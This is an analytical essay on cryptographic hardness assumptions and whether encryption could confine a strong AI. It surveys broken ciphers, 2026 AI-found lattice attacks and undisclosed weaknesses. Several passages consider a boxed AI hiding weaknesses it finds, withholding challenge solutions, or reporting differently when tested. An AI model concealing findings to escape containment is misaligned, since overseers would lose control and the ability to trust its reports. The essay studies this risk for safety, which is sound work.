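ETH had never guaranteed the security of a lock the size of theirs, so its refutation would not have taken a guarantee away. Under ETH, the constant c in the lower bound 2^(cn) was greater than zero but could have been arbitrarily small. If c had been one in a million, the bound for their 1,000-variable formula would have been about 1.0007 steps. ETH also concerned only the hardest formulas, and theirs might have been easy.

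If they had instead relied on concrete security, the estimated number of steps in the best known attack, they would have lost zero bits. That attack takes 1.307^n steps, or about 2^386 for a worst-case formula with 1,000 variables. The October algorithms don't change that figure, because at this size OpenAI's tries all 2^1000 settings and Anthropic's gives no speedup. By contrast, the estimate for Sycamore fell by about 32 bits without anyone refuting a major conjecture.

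A real cipher would not have become less secure either. Breaking a 128-bit cipher can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs thousands of variables to represent the intermediate steps of the encryption. Beyond about 331 variables, the old record algorithm's worst-case bound of 1.307^n steps is larger than the 2^128 guesses needed to try every key.

The concrete estimate survived because the new algorithms happen to be slow, which the operators couldn't have known in advance. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would also have refuted ETH. Ignoring constants, it would have opened the 1,000-variable lock in about three billion steps, a few seconds' work for a laptop.

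## How have cryptographic assumptions fared when people and AI attacked them?

No cipher in common use relied on ETH, so its refutation didn't expose anyone's data. People have attacked the assumptions behind real ciphers for almost fifty years, with very uneven results. One cipher has lost about two bits of security in 28 years, while another was broken less than a month after the US standards agency NIST advanced it in a contest. AI began attacking these assumptions too in 2026, and some of its findings are still secret.

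### Ciphers that collapsed

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key ciphers, which let anyone encrypt a message that only the key's owner can decrypt. The public key is a list of numbers. The sender adds up the numbers in the positions where the message has a 1 and sends the total. With the list 41, 67, 58, 94, the message 1010 becomes 41 + 58 = 99. An eavesdropper has to work out which numbers make up the total, and a list of 100 numbers has 2^100 possible combinations. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete.

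The owner needs a quick way to solve the puzzle, so instead of using a random list, the owner starts with one that makes the puzzle easy and then disguises it. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time way to defeat the basic disguise. Merkle offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that applied the disguise repeatedly, and Ernest Brickell won the money in 1984 by breaking one with 40 layers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. The general knapsack problem is still NP-complete, but these attacks disproved the extra assumption that disguised easy puzzles are as hard as other puzzles.

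MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, lasted longer. It turns any text into a 128-bit fingerprint, and it became a standard part of internet software. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced two different texts with the same fingerprint. Kilian's arguments, the short checkable proofs described earlier, depend on a prover being unable to do this.

NIST's contest for encryption and signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers, opened in 2016, provides a larger sample. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was a finalist. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover the secret key of its smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE, an encryption scheme based on an idea from 2011, to a fourth round. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one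 core of an ordinary computer. The main theorem they used was published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers followed.

In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein counted that attackers had broken 33 of the 69 entries NIST had accepted for the first round, or 48 percent. He called an entry broken if its smallest proposed version had turned out to be easier to break than AES-128, the minimum NIST had asked for. This is a fairly strict standard, since some of those entries might be safe with larger keys.

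Surviving the first round was weaker evidence of security than one might expect, since 25 percent of the entries still unbroken when it ended were broken later. Among the entries that NIST selected for the second round, the figure was 36 percent. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that NIST chose badly, because researchers concentrate on schemes that are still in the running and so are more likely to find their weaknesses. Some of the rejected schemes may have equally serious weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

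### A slow decline and some survivors

Factoring has gradually become easier. In their original paper, the inventors of the RSA cipher recommended numbers of about 200 digits and estimated that factoring one would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or 3.8 billion years at a million operations a second. In 2005 a team at the University of Bonn factored a 200-digit number using the equivalent of about 75 years on a single processor, or around 5 × 10^18 clock cycles, spread over many machines. If one cycle counts as one operation, which is a rough approximation, the original estimate was too high by a factor of about 23,000, a loss of 14 or 15 bits of security over 28 years.

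RSA's users could manage a loss at that speed because they could see the factoring records advance and move to longer keys. A typical key today has 2,048 bits, up from the original recommendation of about 664. SIKE's users would have had no such warning, and longer keys would not have helped, since Castryck and Decru's attack broke even the largest version in under a day.

AES is the best example of a design that lasted. Its predecessor, DES, had a key of only 56 bits, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a key in 56 hours by trying one after another. That same year, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen published the design that became AES. The best public attack on the full AES-128 dates from 2011 and takes about 2^126 steps, a quarter of the work of trying every key. The seven-round attack that researchers found with Claude in 2026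 doesn't change that figure.

Robert McEliece's cipher is twenty years older than AES and appeared in the same year as the knapsack cipher. It relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a scrambled code. In 2008 researchers broke it at the size McEliece originally suggested, but a moderately larger key restored its security. Hardly anyone uses it, because the smallest public key in its modern form is about 261,000 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM, the lattice-based encryption standard from NIST's contest.

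| Design | Public since | Best public attack | Age at the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack cipher | 1978 | Basic version broken in 1982 | 4 years |
| SIKE | 2011 | All versions broken in 2022 | 11 years |
| MD5 | 1992 | Two texts with one fingerprint in 2004 | 12 years |
| Rainbow | 2005 | Smallest version broken in 2022 | 17 years |
| RSA | 1977 | 829-bit number factored in 2020 | 43 years |
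| McEliece | 1978 | Original size broken in 2008 | 30 years |
| AES-128 | 1998 | A quarter of the work of trying every key, in 2011 | 13 years |

The first four designs had been public for between 4 and 17 years when they were broken, so surviving a decade of study is weak evidence that a design is secure. The number of years is also a crude measure of scrutiny, because thousands of people have worked on AES, while only a small group of specialists knew the mathematics behind SIKE.

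Several of the broken schemes also had simpler relatives that were not broken. Rainbow is a more elaborate version of a 1999 signature scheme that remains secure against known attacks, and the attack on SIKE did not affect other schemes from the same branch of mathematics. The elaborate versions had extra structure, usually to make them faster or smaller, and attackers exploited it. But attackers haven't always been able to exploit structure. In 2002 two cryptographers argued that AES's neat algebraic structure might allow an attack, but other researchers found that their method didn't work.

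AES and McEliece's cipher have survived attack, but they are of limited use for building an encrypted box because neither lets anyone run a program on encrypted data. The practical schemes that allow this rely on structured lattice problems, which are considerably newer. Learning With Errors dates from 2005 and Ring-LWE from 2010.

### Earlier attacks on lattices

Cryptographers had reasons to worry about structured lattice problems before anyone applied AI to them. In 2014 the information-security arm of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, disclosed that it had abandoned Soliloquy, its own structured lattice scheme, after finding a quantum attack on it. Other researchers then found fast quantum algorithms for related problems, but none of these worked against Ring-LWE.

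People have also claimed much more than they could prove. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, and within eight days two other researchers had independently found an error that he couldn't fix. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes a similar claim from summer 2026, which another paper had connected to ML-KEM. By 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm itself can't work, so repairing Simon's analysis wouldn't help. Other people could refute both claims so quickly because they were public.

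### Anthropic's four papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The main result was a quantum attack that its unreleased Claude models had found (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). Two weeks earlier the company had shown its findings to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected*, 2026).

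The attack concerns module lattices, which organise their numbers into blocks. The degree n is the size of each block, and the rank k is the number of blocks. Ring-LWE has a single block. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA have several, each with n = 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

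n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is an unspecified polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in n, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, with n = 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is 2^100, while 2^n is 2^1024. But the rank appears in the exponent, so the cost rises exponentially as the number of blocks grows.

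CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Without the omitted factors, the formula gives only 2^64 for n = 256, because log n is 8 and 256^8 is 2^64. If the poly(k) factor accounts for the difference, it must be larger than 15. The designers of ML-KEM put the best earlier attack on its smallest version at about 2^151 elementary operations, which is already out of reach. At the sizes in use, the new attack is therefore much worse than the old ones, and it also needs a large quantum computer. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it needs.

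Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) why cryptographers care anyway. The most practical earlier attacks ignored the special structure of these lattices, so designers had assumed that they were about as hard to attack as ordinary ones. The new result shows that a quantum computer can exploit the structure at very large degrees. Ryan advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now, because rushing to replace their keys is more likely to cause a security problem.

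Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this "meaningful evidence" that unstructured lattices can withstand quantum computers. It is stronger evidence than a failed human search would be, because the same research did produce a result against structured lattices. How much stronger depends on how thoroughly the models searched, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood the attacks, and how much effort they spent on each.

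CIRG also mentions slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices, which use OpenAI's refutation of ETH and are separate from Anthropic's result. The 3-SAT algorithm behind that refutation offers no speedup on any instance a computer could store, so these attacks are also mainly of theoretical interest for now.

### How much does an impractical attack matter?

Aaronson's first reaction, in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written just before the paper came out, was that nobody could still consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. When NIST chose these problems in 2022, he had asked people "why dance on the ledge?" instead of accepting larger keys and a less structured problem, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. But he didn't consider the attack an imminent danger, because it needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge,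 and the systems that use Module-LWE apparently don't rely on it alone.

After Anthropic released the paper, Aaronson added an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The update links to what he calls very helpful comments by Chris Peikert, one of the inventors of Ring-LWE. Aaronson now thought that the most important new fact was the exponential dependence on the rank. The effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

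In *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht calls the attack "a total nothing result", since it would need a quantum computer larger than the universe and, in his view, quantum computers don't exist. He points out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor's much more practical attack on it. He also blames Anthropic for holding back the papers for two weeks while rumours spread that AI had broken the internet's encryption.

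Recht is right about the attack as published. It is harder to judge whether the attack will stay impractical, and one precedent is discouraging. In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu and three colleagues found a quasi-polynomial classical algorithm for discrete logarithms in certain number systems whose special structure made them convenient for hardware. Other researchers examined two systems that were supposed to offer 128 bits of security, and concluded that one was unaffected and the other still had about 95 bits. In 2014 a third team improved the methods, estimated the first system's security at about 59 bits, and broke the second completely. Discrete logarithms in number systems without that structure were not affected.

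The lattice attack would have to improve much further to threaten a system that takes 2^1000 operations to break. A loss of 69 bits, as in the first of those two systems, would still leave 2^931. CIRG expects improvements in the near future and says the important question is whether they will reduce the computation needed to break practical systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

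### What the attack means for an encrypted box

Efficient FHE looks more exposed to the new attack than ML-KEM does. NIST's standards keep the degree n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, which makes the attack exponentially harder. FHE schemes such as CKKS normally use a single large block, with n = 65,536 in *Cachemir*, and the attack improves as the number of blocks falls and the degree rises.

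Raising the degree n from 256 to 65,536 multiplies it by 256. Against the older attacks, which take exponential time, the number of bits of security would also grow by a factor of about 256 if everything else stayed the same. In the new formula, the exponent is proportional to (log n)^2, which grows only by a factor of 4, from 64 to 256. Enlarging the block could therefore add much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

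This result doesn't show that anyone could break an encrypted box, even with a large quantum computer. CIRG estimated the computation needed to attack the NIST standards, not FHE. As an illustration, n^(log n) is 2^256 at n = 65,536, so the attack would beat 128-bit security only if the omitted factor in the exponent were below one half. That factor is apparently above 15 for the smallest NIST versions. It might be lower for a single block, but it would have to be at least 30 times lower. The result also covers only some versions of Ring-LWE, and Ryan notes that details such as the amount of noise strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

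As with any quantum attack on the box, the danger would come from someone outside it. That person might record the encrypted computation and decrypt it years later, after people or AI had improved the method.

Operators could avoid the problem by using unstructured LWE, in which the AI-assisted search increased confidence. FHE schemes of this kind have existed since 2011. But the structure saves a great deal of space and makes it practical to pack thousands of numbers into each ciphertext. Without it, an already very slow box would be much slower. Operators could compromise by using several smaller blocks instead of one large one, as ML-KEM does, but each multiplication would then take more work.

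CIRG recommends that people who adopt the NIST standards choose the highest security level their application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. All of this is feasible for ordinary communication, but an FHE box can't easily combine schemes because every practical FHE scheme relies on lattices. Replacing a broken scheme quickly also wouldn't help much, since anyone who had recorded the earlier computation could still decrypt it.

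### Weaknesses found by unreleased models

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA's new reason, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

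Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the agencies' warning might or might not refer to Anthropic's lattice research, and that the NSA's guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened any of the algorithms it lists. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists a day later that the discovery behind the warning was new and valid, concerned other algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He declined to name the algorithms or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

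On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that these were the weaknesses their unreleased models had found. The two companies had found them separately, "in recent months". They say the weaknesses have always existed, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not named the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

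None of this establishes how serious the weaknesses are. The agencies denied only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Whitehouse went further and said there is no immediate threat. He expected any exploitation to remain a national security matter, beyond the reach of criminals. According to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Together, these accounts describe something more useful to an attacker than the lattice result but short of a working break.

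The behaviour of people who know the details is also evidence, but it is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Apple, Google, Microsoft and three other companies joined them in urging everyone to move as soon as possible. The NCSC, which learned of the discovery through classified channels, has kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said organisations should stop treating those dates as optional.

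The announcements also made part of Recht's criticism out of date. On 1 December he assumed that the lattice papers fully explained the rumours, including Aaronson's remark in late November that AI companies were sitting on "one or more bombshells" in cryptography, but the companies had other results as well. Recht was also mocking rumours that a company had already broken the internet's encryption, and Axios reports that the companies have not done so.

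### What changed when AI found the weaknesses

Beullens published his break of Rainbow, and Castryck and Decru published theirs of SIKE, so anyone using those schemes could find out within days. The companies and the US government, however, had been discussing the 2026 weaknesses privately since the summer, according to Axios. People who rely on the affected systems learned only in December that a problem exists, and neither the companies nor the agencies have told them exactly where it is.

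Such secret knowledge has a precedent. By 1974, IBM's designers knew of a powerful general method for attacking ciphers and strengthened DES against it. They kept the method secret at the NSA's request, and academics didn't publish it until about 1990. So the absence of a public attack has never proved that nobody had one. In the past, though, the people most likely to be ahead of published research worked for intelligence agencies or close to them. In 2026, two private companies independently got ahead of it using AI models within the same few months, which suggests that another company or government with comparable models could do so too. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly write that "American labs are not the only research labs". According to Axios, the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

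The researchers learned of these weaknesses because they were testing the models' abilities in cryptography and could examine the results. The operators of an encrypted box, however, would be relying on a cipher to contain a similar or stronger model, which would have a reason to hide any weakness it found. They could first ask other models to search for weaknesses, but a failed search would be some evidence that the cipher is secure only if those models were about as capable as the one in the box and reported their findings honestly.

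## What makes a hardness assumption acceptable against a strong optimizer?

Cryptographers have published several criteria for deciding which hardness assumptions to trust. They prefer an assumption that is simple, can be disproved if it is false, doesn't depend on the scheme it protects, has survived years of attack, and makes almost every key strong. They had human attackers in mind, and only some of these criteria still work against an adversary that finds algorithms people have missed.

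### Could anyone show that it is false?

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor tells a story in which a cryptographer, Alice, has designed a scheme with very short signatures. Another cryptographer, Bob, asks what assumption its security rests on. Her assumption is that someone who has seen many valid signatures still can't produce a new one. Bob can't tell whether this differs from assuming that the scheme is secure. If it doesn't, Alice's proof of security is circular.

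Naor proposed judging an assumption by how easily someone could show that it is false. Ideally, the designer publishes a short challenge that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, and everyone can quickly check the solution. Factoring suits this well because anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

Rare weak keys make a hardness assumption difficult to test with a single challenge. Suppose the assumption allows one key in a million to be easy to factor, but the true rate is one in 500,000. The assumption is false, but a random challenge would almost certainly use a hard key. Naor found a short condition that picks out roughly a million keys, so whoever takes up the challenge can look for an easy one among them. Other assumptions are harder to test.

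| Assumption | How someone could show it is false | Naor's category |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Solve one short public challenge | Efficiently falsifiable |
| Nobody can decrypt RSA messages without the key | Solve any item on a very long list of challenges | Falsifiable |
| AES is secure | Hand over a program that breaks it, for others to run | Somewhat falsifiable |
| Anyone who outputs a certain pair of numbers knows the exponent behind it | No clear way | None |

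AES gets a low grade for falsifiability because a secure cipher has to withstand an attacker who chooses which messages to have encrypted and adapts to the results, and no fixed challenge can test every such attack. Naor also found no simpler assumption to base its security on than that AES itself is secure. But AES has barely weakened in 28 years, so a low grade doesn't predict failure.

A public challenge worked as intended in July 2026. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures for two challenge keys of HAWK-256, a small version of the HAWK signature scheme. A separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that Claude's attack still takes exponential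 time but roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Doubling the key size could in theory repair the scheme, but would make it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

But a challenge works only if whoever can solve it is willing to reveal the solution, and an AI confined by HAWK would have a reason to withhold it.

### Simple, and independent of the scheme

*Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015) argues that a security proof is only as good as the assumption it relies on. The paper considers falsifiability too permissive a criterion because it can admit assumptions that merely restate that a scheme is secure. Its main principle is that an assumption should be independent of the scheme that uses it. People were trying to factor numbers long before RSA existed, whereas an assumption tailored to one scheme may have been examined only by its designers and a few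 reviewers.

They were responding to a sharp increase in new assumptions. In *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, Koblitz and Menezes (2010) had already complained that newcomers expect a small set of natural, well-studied problems but find "a menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems." Oded Goldreich, in notes for a 2013 panel titled *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, thought cryptographers could learn from complexity theorists, who work with a few famous conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

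Christiano's encrypted box only partly meets this standard. It relies on the hardness of Learning With Errors (LWE), a simple problem defined independently of homomorphic encryption. But it also relies on circular security, the assumption that the host can safely hold the secret key encrypted under itself, which is a claim about the encryption scheme.

Simplicity still helps against a strong optimizer, because an attack might exploit any extra feature of a problem, as happened with SIKE and Rainbow. But simplicity doesn't guarantee that an assumption is true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) fits in one sentence and has nothing to do with any particular cipher, yet it was false.

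### Years of attack

Naor's classification doesn't account for how long people have tried to break an assumption, although he calls this history a major reason for adopting one. A strong optimizer weakens this criterion more than any other. ETH stood for 27 years although an 18-page elementary refutation existed. The hundreds of papers that used ETH didn't make it much safer to rely on, because most researchers who used it were deriving consequences from it rather than trying to refute it.

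Until recently, McEliece's cipher was the best example of a public-key scheme trusted because of its age. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that in August 2026, when the cipher was nearly 50 years old, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on it. Preliminary estimates of the computation the attack requires fall below the security thresholds NIST had set. An attack can fall below such a threshold and still require far too much computation to carry out. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes a similar distinction between weakening a hardness assumption and breaking a standardized scheme. Even so, people had studied the cipher for decades without finding this attack.

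Anyone counting the years a scheme has survived also has to allow for unpublished weaknesses like those that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026.

### Making almost every key strong

A problem can be hard in the worst case even if many of the keys based on it are weak. Cai and Cusick (1999) point out that even a proof that factoring is hard wouldn't assure RSA users that their own keys are hard to factor. A strong optimizer could look for a flaw that affects only one key in a thousand and wait for someone to use such a key.

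In 1996 Miklós Ajtai addressed this problem for lattices, the regular grids of points behind LWE. A typical lattice problem is to find the grid point nearest to the origin, other than the origin itself, in hundreds of dimensions. Ajtai's abstract, in ECCC's *Reports tagged with worst-case complexity*, describes a way to generate random lattices. If an efficient method finds a short vector (a grid point close to the origin) in these lattices at least half the time, another efficient method solves three standard problems on every lattice. So if those problems are hard for any lattices at all, finding short vectors in Ajtai's random lattices is hard too.

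Oded Regev proved a similar result for LWE in 2005. In a later survey, Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives a miniature example with four unknown numbers on a clock with 17 hours. One equation is

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8,

and each equation may be off by 1. The answer is (0, 13, 9, 11), which gives 7 here instead of 8. Regev showed that a fast method for solving random problems of this kind, at large sizes, would also solve certain lattice problems in the worst case.

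Regev's reduction in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* used a quantum computer, so even a classical algorithm for learning with errors would have given only a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Classical hardness of learning with errors*, by Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues, later gave a classical reduction.

These reductions are theorems, so they hold however capable the attacker is, an advantage none of the other criteria has. But a reduction only transfers the risk to another problem. Ajtai (1998), in *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems*, wrote that no methods existed for proving such problems hard, so researchers had to take the hardness of some of them as an axiom. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that the lattice problems behind LWE are hard, because the reductions use approximate versions of these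 problems, and theorists have evidence that versions this approximate are not NP-hard.

A reduction also doesn't show that a particular key is long enough. Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork designed an encryption scheme with a worst-case proof of this kind. In *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem*, Phong Nguyen and Jacques Stern attacked it experimentally and concluded that secure keys would have to be impractically large. The theorem was correct, but it only described what happens as keys grow and didn't give the size needed for security.

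For Ring-LWE, the reduction covers only lattices with a special symmetry. Ring-LWE gets many equations from one list of coefficients by repeatedly shifting the list one place and changing the sign of the coefficient that wraps around to the other end. Regev notes that a basic version of the problem becomes easy without the sign change. He also warned that problems on symmetric lattices might be easier than those on general ones, and that the reductions might lead someone to algorithms for solving them. In 2026 Anthropic's models found that a quantum computer can exploit the structure of some of these lattices.

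### Five possible worlds

Even the best criteria don't show how much a type of encryption assumes. Impagliazzo (1995) addressed this in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* by describing five possible worlds, none of which mathematicians have yet ruled out. He illustrated them with a teacher called Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to present the answer to the class afterwards. Similarly, the operators of a cryptographic lock need a problem that they can solve and the AI can't.

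| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equally useful | Nothing, because Gauss solves any problem whose answer is easy to check |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard cases, but are easy on average | Spend a week finding a problem that takes Gauss a day |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Set problems that neither of them can solve |
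| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Set problems that only he can solve |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on an answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

P ≠ NP rules out only Algorithmica, one of Impagliazzo's five possible worlds. Ciphers such as AES can be secure only if two others are ruled out too: Heuristica, where NP problems may be hard in the worst case but are easy on average, and Pessiland, where some are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Pessiland would be the most frustrating outcome for an operator, who needs hard problems with known solutions that can serve as keys. As Fortnow summarizes it in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), people there can easily create hard problems, but not hard problems whose solutions they know.

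Public-key encryption exists only in Cryptomania, so relying on it requires ruling out the other four worlds. The same is true of the fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) in Christiano's box. Ron Rothblum proved in 2011 that even secret-key homomorphic encryption can be converted into public-key encryption, so nobody could build the box in Minicrypt.

Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995 every public-key scheme he considered secure was a variant of one of three systems, and fast methods for factoring and discrete logarithms would have broken them all. Researchers have since developed lattice schemes, but most public-key encryption still relies either on factoring and discrete logarithms or on lattices and error-correcting codes. By contrast, any one-way function is enough to build a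 secret-key cipher, whether or not the function has a neat mathematical structure.

AI Frontiers suggests that recent failures of public-key schemes may not be a coincidence. Any mathematics with enough structure to let strangers agree on a secret might also have enough to help an attacker, in which case we would live in Minicrypt. This is speculation, since many public-key schemes have no known practical attack. Proving it would require a way to break every possible scheme, including those nobody has invented.

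AI's success with practical NP problems is also weak evidence about which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in. In *rethinking hueristica* (2024), Fortnow observes that computers now solve many such problems while cryptography remains unbroken, as if we lived in both Heuristica and Cryptomania, which Impagliazzo's definitions rule out. Fortnow's explanation is that problems from ordinary life can be easy even if NP problems are not easy on average. So an AI that schedules airline crews perfectly might be no closer to finding a random AES key.

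### When the adversary chooses the target

A strong optimizer can attack any assumption that a system relies on, not just the one its operators studied most carefully, so each additional assumption gives it another target. Operators therefore need to consider how many assumptions they rely on as well as how strong each one is, including the less visible assumptions about random numbers and software signatures.

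Layering encryption schemes can reduce the risk. If operators encrypt a message with one scheme and then encrypt the result with another, using separate keys, the AI has to break both to read the message. For example, if each layer had a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

Now suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points in each layer's chance of failure come from a shared cause that breaks both layers whenever it occurs. This cause alone gives a 2 percent chance of losing both. The remaining 3 points are independent and add about 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09 percent, for a total of about 2.1 percent, which is more than eight times the figure for independent layers.

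| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

A third layer hardly helps, and no number of layers can bring the risk below 2 percent. Removing the shared cause would help more.

Some shared causes of failure are easy to recognise, such as a faulty random number generator that produces the keys for both layers. Mathematical causes can be much less obvious. Few people would have expected 3-SAT and lattice problems to weaken together before the refutation of ETH led to the classical attacks on structured lattices that CIRG mentions.

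Using unrelated mathematics for each layer, as CIRG recommends, reduces the risk that an AI breaks both, but can't remove it. An AI that breaks one well-studied scheme is probably much better at mathematics than the people who studied that scheme, so it is more likely to break the other one too.

Leonid Levin took the idea of layers to its limit by constructing a function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. Roughly, the function runs every short program on a separate piece of the input and outputs all the results. Reversing it requires reversing all those programs, including whichever one is hard to reverse. An operator wouldn't need to know which hardness assumption is correct, only that one-way functions exist, as they do in Minicrypt and Cryptomania. But the function would be secure only at input sizes far too large to use.

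### Could AI make assumptions safer?

Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people should welcome discoveries like Anthropic's lattice attack. Confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, she believes, and AI can provide more scrutiny than people can, as well as help design stronger schemes. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, since she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption products. But Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar argument for testing their models, and Green, quoted in Willison (2026), called this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers. The world is already replacing its public-key encryption, so weaknesses found now can influence what replaces it. Green hopes that people will gain real confidence in the problems that survive, unless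 the world turns out to be Minicrypt, where secure public-key encryption is impossible.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new scheme has a feasible attack, and that human experts would find such an attack 60 percent of the time. If they search and fail, the chance that one exists falls to about 29 percent. Suppose AI models then search too, and would find and report 80 percent of the attacks that people miss. If they also fail, the chance falls to about 7 percent.

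If the models hid whatever they found, the chance would remain 29 percent. Operators could check for this by planting weaknesses in test schemes and seeing whether the models report them. But this would only test weaknesses people already know about, and models may behave differently when they find new ones.

Goldwasser also hopes that AI will help discover fundamental limits on what it takes to break a cryptosystem. A proved limit would be far better than a failed search for an attack, because it would apply to every attacker.

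The limits that AI has proved so far, however, are much too weak for a lock. According to Aaronson, the best known way to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix takes about 2^n operations, or 2^128 for n = 128. If the unspecified constant in Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP bound is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the proved minimum is about 11,000 operations, fewer than the matrix's 16,384 entries. A lock would need a proof that the minimum is close to 2^128, for ordinary computers as well as arithmetic circuits, and for typical keys as well as the hardest to break.

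### Ranking the options

The table ranks the main options by how well they would withstand a strong optimizer. It covers only the mathematics, and the ranking is based on what was public in early December 2026.

| Rank | Option | Reasons for its place | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information-theoretic methods, such as the one-time pad and secret sharing | No algorithm can break them | Long keys, or several computers that must stay separate |
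| 2 | Symmetric ciphers and hashes with large margins | They need only Minicrypt, and decades of attacks have barely weakened the best ones | They don't allow computing on encrypted data |
| 3 | Unstructured lattices | LWE has a worst-case reduction, and AI found no better attack on mainstream schemes | Large keys and slow computation |
| 4 | Structured lattices | Known attacks are impractical, but a quantum computer can exploit the structure | Anyone who needs efficient FHE depends on them |
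| 5 | Factoring and elliptic curves | Shor's algorithm breaks them on a large quantum computer | Longer keys help little against it |
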